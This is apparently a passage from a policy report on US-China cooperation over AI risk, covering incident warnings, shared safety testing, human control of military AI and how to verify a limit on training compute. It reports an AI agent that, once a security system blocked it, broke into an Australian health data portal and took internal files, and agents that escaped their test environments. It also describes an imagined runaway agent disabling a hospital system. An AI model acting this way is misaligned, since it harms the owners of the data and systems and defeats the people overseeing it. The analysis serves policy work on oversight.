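A similar incident happened in Australia in June 2026, when a security system blocked an OpenAI agent that was gathering health data. CCTV reports that the agent then broke into the data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI discovered this only during a review in August, and told the Australian authorities by email on 10 September. A channel between governments would have been no use before the review, because OpenAI could not have told the American government about a breach it had not yet discovered.

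In the imagined case, the hospital would probably notice first, because its appointments had stopped. Its engineers would see traffic from rented American servers but would not know who was behind it. In Yicai's *中美AI合作有何新空间* (2026), the economist Zhang Rui writes that one of the main problems for the two governments to solve is how to tell a technical fault from a crime or an act by a state.

The hospital would report the attack to the Chinese authorities, whose rules require operators to report serious network incidents within hours. The American developer would have no general federal duty to report. California's AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but its definition of such an incident might not cover a broken appointment system. Beijing would therefore probably have to ask Washington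 what was happening, and Washington would have to work out which company to call. The channel would probably need dedicated technical staff as well as the domestic reporting rules that Triolo calls for.

Triolo's trigger would require a warning as soon as the developer found that its agent had entered the hospital's network. If the governments warned each other only about serious harm, as in Chan's example, the warning might come after the appointment system had failed. The earlier trigger would give the hospital time to shut the agent out, but it would produce many more warnings, and officials might begin to ignore them.

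One possible compromise is to borrow from public health. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) compares AI risk to disease. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a government asks four questions about an outbreak, including whether it is serious and whether it may spread abroad. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the organisation within 24 hours. Under an AI version, a government might ask whether an agent had gone beyond its instructions, entered a system in the other country, interrupted an essential service or was still running. The hospital case would meet the first two tests before any appointments were lost. But officials might not comply. China concealed the early spread of SARS in 2002 and 2003, and local officials or company managers could hide an AI incident for the same reasons.

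The first message would need to give only the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent had used, whether the company had stopped the agent and how the hospital could keep it out. It could leave out the model's name and logs. Even so, Chinese officials would learn that an American agent could get through that kind of defence, and Beijing's reply would show American officials what the hospital monitors. If Washington knew about the intrusion only because its spies were watching Chinese networks, a warning might expose the spies. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

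A government could cheat by not reporting an intrusion. The company involved would avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, and the government could keep the software flaw for its own hackers. But if Washington hid an intrusion, Beijing might trace it anyway and treat it as a deliberate attack.

A government could also abuse the channel by deliberately attacking the hospital and then blaming a runaway agent. Beijing could ask for the agent's logs to test that story, but even an honest American government would be reluctant to share them because they would reveal a lot about the model. A warning can therefore help calm a crisis, but it doesn't prove that the incident was an accident.

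The channel would be least useful if someone in a third country had run the agent on a Chinese open-weight model. The developer would have no logs, and neither government could order anyone to stop the agent. The two governments could still tell each other that they were not responsible and share what the hospital had seen.

### Comparing safety tests

Bessent has proposed that the two governments compare how they test advanced models. In a November column for Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the talks address a more demanding subject, namely what developers must do before they release a system. To discuss either, officials would have to describe their test procedures and possibly some results.

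Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine the risks of this kind of exchange. Safety research can make AI more capable. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made them better behaved but also more useful. Cooperation can also reveal secrets, help the weaker country catch up, or let one side hide a flaw in software that both will use. Testing what an AI model knows about biological weapons is especially sensitive because a good test contains knowledge about how to make them.

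Bucknall and colleagues conclude that joint work may be safest on shared protocols and ways of verifying an agreement. Protocols for isolating agents during tests would be a good start, since OpenAI's agents and China's Kimi K3 both got out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. A company can explain how it built a more secure test environment without revealing much about the model inside. The study compares only the risks of cooperation, so it does not show that these subjects are the most beneficial.

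Scientists in the two countries already know each other's work. China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. In the Sandia National Laboratories study, Noelle Camp and Michael Bachman recommend bringing more technical experts into unofficial dialogues. They want American national laboratories, including Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center, to organise some of these, which would give some of the work to their employer.

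Neither government would gain much by cheating at this stage, because a bad test result would not oblige it to do anything. Each would have more reason to withhold its best tests or report flattering results if failing a test meant delaying a release. Even without cheating, each side would use the exchange to study the other. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials value the talks because they offer insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese delegates who know this have a reason to say as little as possible.

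### Keeping people in military decisions

Camp and Bachman also suggest official talks on military AI that would build on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. The two governments would have to tell each other which decisions a person must make and what that person must be able to check. These disclosures could reveal how quickly their forces can react and what happens when a weapon loses contact with its operator.

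A mistake that CNN reported on 19 September shows why the details matter. According to CCTV's summary, an intelligence analyst used a chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer looked at the report again and found that the analyst had produced it with AI. A rule that a human must be "involved" would not have required the officer's check, because a person had already accepted the chatbot's answer.

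Neither side could reliably check from outside whether the other was following a rule that human operators must approve targets. A drone that chooses its own targets can look the same as one that waits for approval, and an army can change from one to the other with a software update. Switching secretly would be of little use in peacetime but might be very useful on the first day of a war, so each army would have the strongest reason to break the rule when it mattered most.

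Cooperating on nuclear safety is easier because a country benefits when its rival's weapons are safe. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. The design was simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Washington could share methods for keeping AI out of launch decisions in the same way, without needing to check whether Beijing used them.

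### Limiting training

A limit on training would restrain developers more than any of the other commitments, and it would require the most disclosure. Each government would have to declare where its advanced chips were and what its largest training runs were for, and might have to let foreigners examine some of the records. The other government could learn trade secrets and the locations of data centres that it might want to sabotage in a crisis. A government that cheated could gain a lead in a technology that both consider decisive.

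The simplest limit would cap the amount of computing in a single training run. Biden's order required developers to report any run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Suppose that a treaty banned larger ones. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40 per cent of that in practice. The number of chips and days needed to reach the limit would be:

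10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

A developer with 32,000 of these chips would reach the limit in 90 days. One with 3,000 would need more than two and a half years, and the model would be out of date by then. Anyone who wanted to break a training limit quickly would therefore need tens of thousands of chips, which makes the limit easier to check than a ban on ideas or software.

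The limit would weaken over time, so negotiators would have to keep lowering it. Newer chips do more work, so anyone cheating would need fewer of them, and better methods produce the same ability with less computing. Developers also improve models after the main training run by having them practise tasks and generate new training data. An inspector may find it hard to distinguish this work from ordinary customer use.

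### How to check a training limit

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, rejects such an agreement because he thinks nobody could tell whether China was keeping it. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in September, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about the long term in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely independent ways for states to check rules on AI systems that use thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. If a government defeated one method, another might still detect the violation. But they say only that states could "eventually" verify compliance, because some of the technology has not yet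 been built or thoroughly tested.

The main methods differ a great deal in how ready they are.

| Method | What it can show | State of readiness in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large data centres are and roughly how much power they use | Available now | Cannot show what the chips are doing |
| Chip counts and location checks | How much computing power a country has and where | Partly available | Smuggled chips and China's own production |
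| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are present | Familiar from arms control, but needs consent | Undeclared sites |
| Checks on computing workloads | Whether chips are training a large model | Mostly research | Tampering, disguised training and trade secrets |
| Whistleblowers and evaluators inside companies | What staff are really building | Voluntary at some American companies | Fear of punishment, especially in China |

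Satellites can find the biggest sites, but 32,000 H100 chips would use only about 40 megawatts, including cooling, which is not unusual for a commercial data centre.

Chip counts would narrow the search, and governments could begin with sales records because few factories make the best chips. But the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. The low estimate is enough chips to reach the limit in the example above in most of a year, and the high estimate is enough to reach it within weeks. China would also have to declare the chips that Huawei and other domestic companies make, which American sales records do not cover.

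Software can help establish where a chip is. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built an optional tool that estimates a chip's location. Beijing may not trust such tools. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden ways to track them or shut them down. Nvidia denied it. China would find it easier to accept a monitoring device that engineers from both countries had designed and examined together than one from an American company.

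Inspectors could visit a declared data centre, compare the chips' serial numbers with a list and see how the machines are connected, but this would not show them what the chips had been computing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training, and the developer would keep a record of its data and settings. An inspector would later choose part of the record, rerun that stage of training and see whether it produced the same snapshot. A snapshot that matched no record would suggest hidden training.

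The developer would need to do all this without revealing its data or its finished model, so the inspector would probably have to work on a secure computer inside the building. The chips would also need software that their owner could not alter. Governments have not yet tried such a system under any treaty.

Employees may be the best source of information on undeclared sites, because an engineer would know whether a "weather centre" was training a language model. American employees can go to the press or Congress, and several have spoken publicly about their fears. Chinese employees would take a much greater risk by speaking out, and the authorities already control some of their travel. A treaty that relied heavily on whistleblowers would therefore expose American cheating more often than Chinese cheating.

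Sacks is right that Washington could not now verify a Chinese training limit with the confidence a treaty would require. It could find large data centres and estimate their capacity, but it would need Beijing's help to learn what the chips were being used for. His comparison with the Cold War is less convincing, because the two superpowers had to develop verification methods then too.

### How reliable the checks must be

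Verification does not have to catch every violation. In the two-state model's prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 5, compared with 0 for mutual restraint and −9.75 if both race. Suppose that the rival detects cheating with probability d, early enough to start racing without falling behind. The cheat's expected result is then

5(1 − d) − 9.75d.

This is below zero when d is more than about 34 per cent, so a chance of detection just over one in three is enough to deter cheating. The required chance rises with the advantage from racing alone. If that advantage were worth 20 instead of 10, the rival would need to detect about 61 per cent of violations.

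In the assurance game, neither government would gain anything by cheating, so the checks would serve mainly to reassure each that the other was complying.

These figures are illustrative, but they show why the speed of detection matters as much as its accuracy. If a rival discovers a secret training run only after the finished model is in use, the threat to start racing comes too late. American developers are often only months apart, so a method that takes a year to prove a violation would deter very little.

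The two governments could start developing these methods before agreeing on any limit. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a precedent. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but the US Senate had not approved it, partly because American officials doubted that they could check Soviet compliance. In the experiment, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The treaty came into force two years later.
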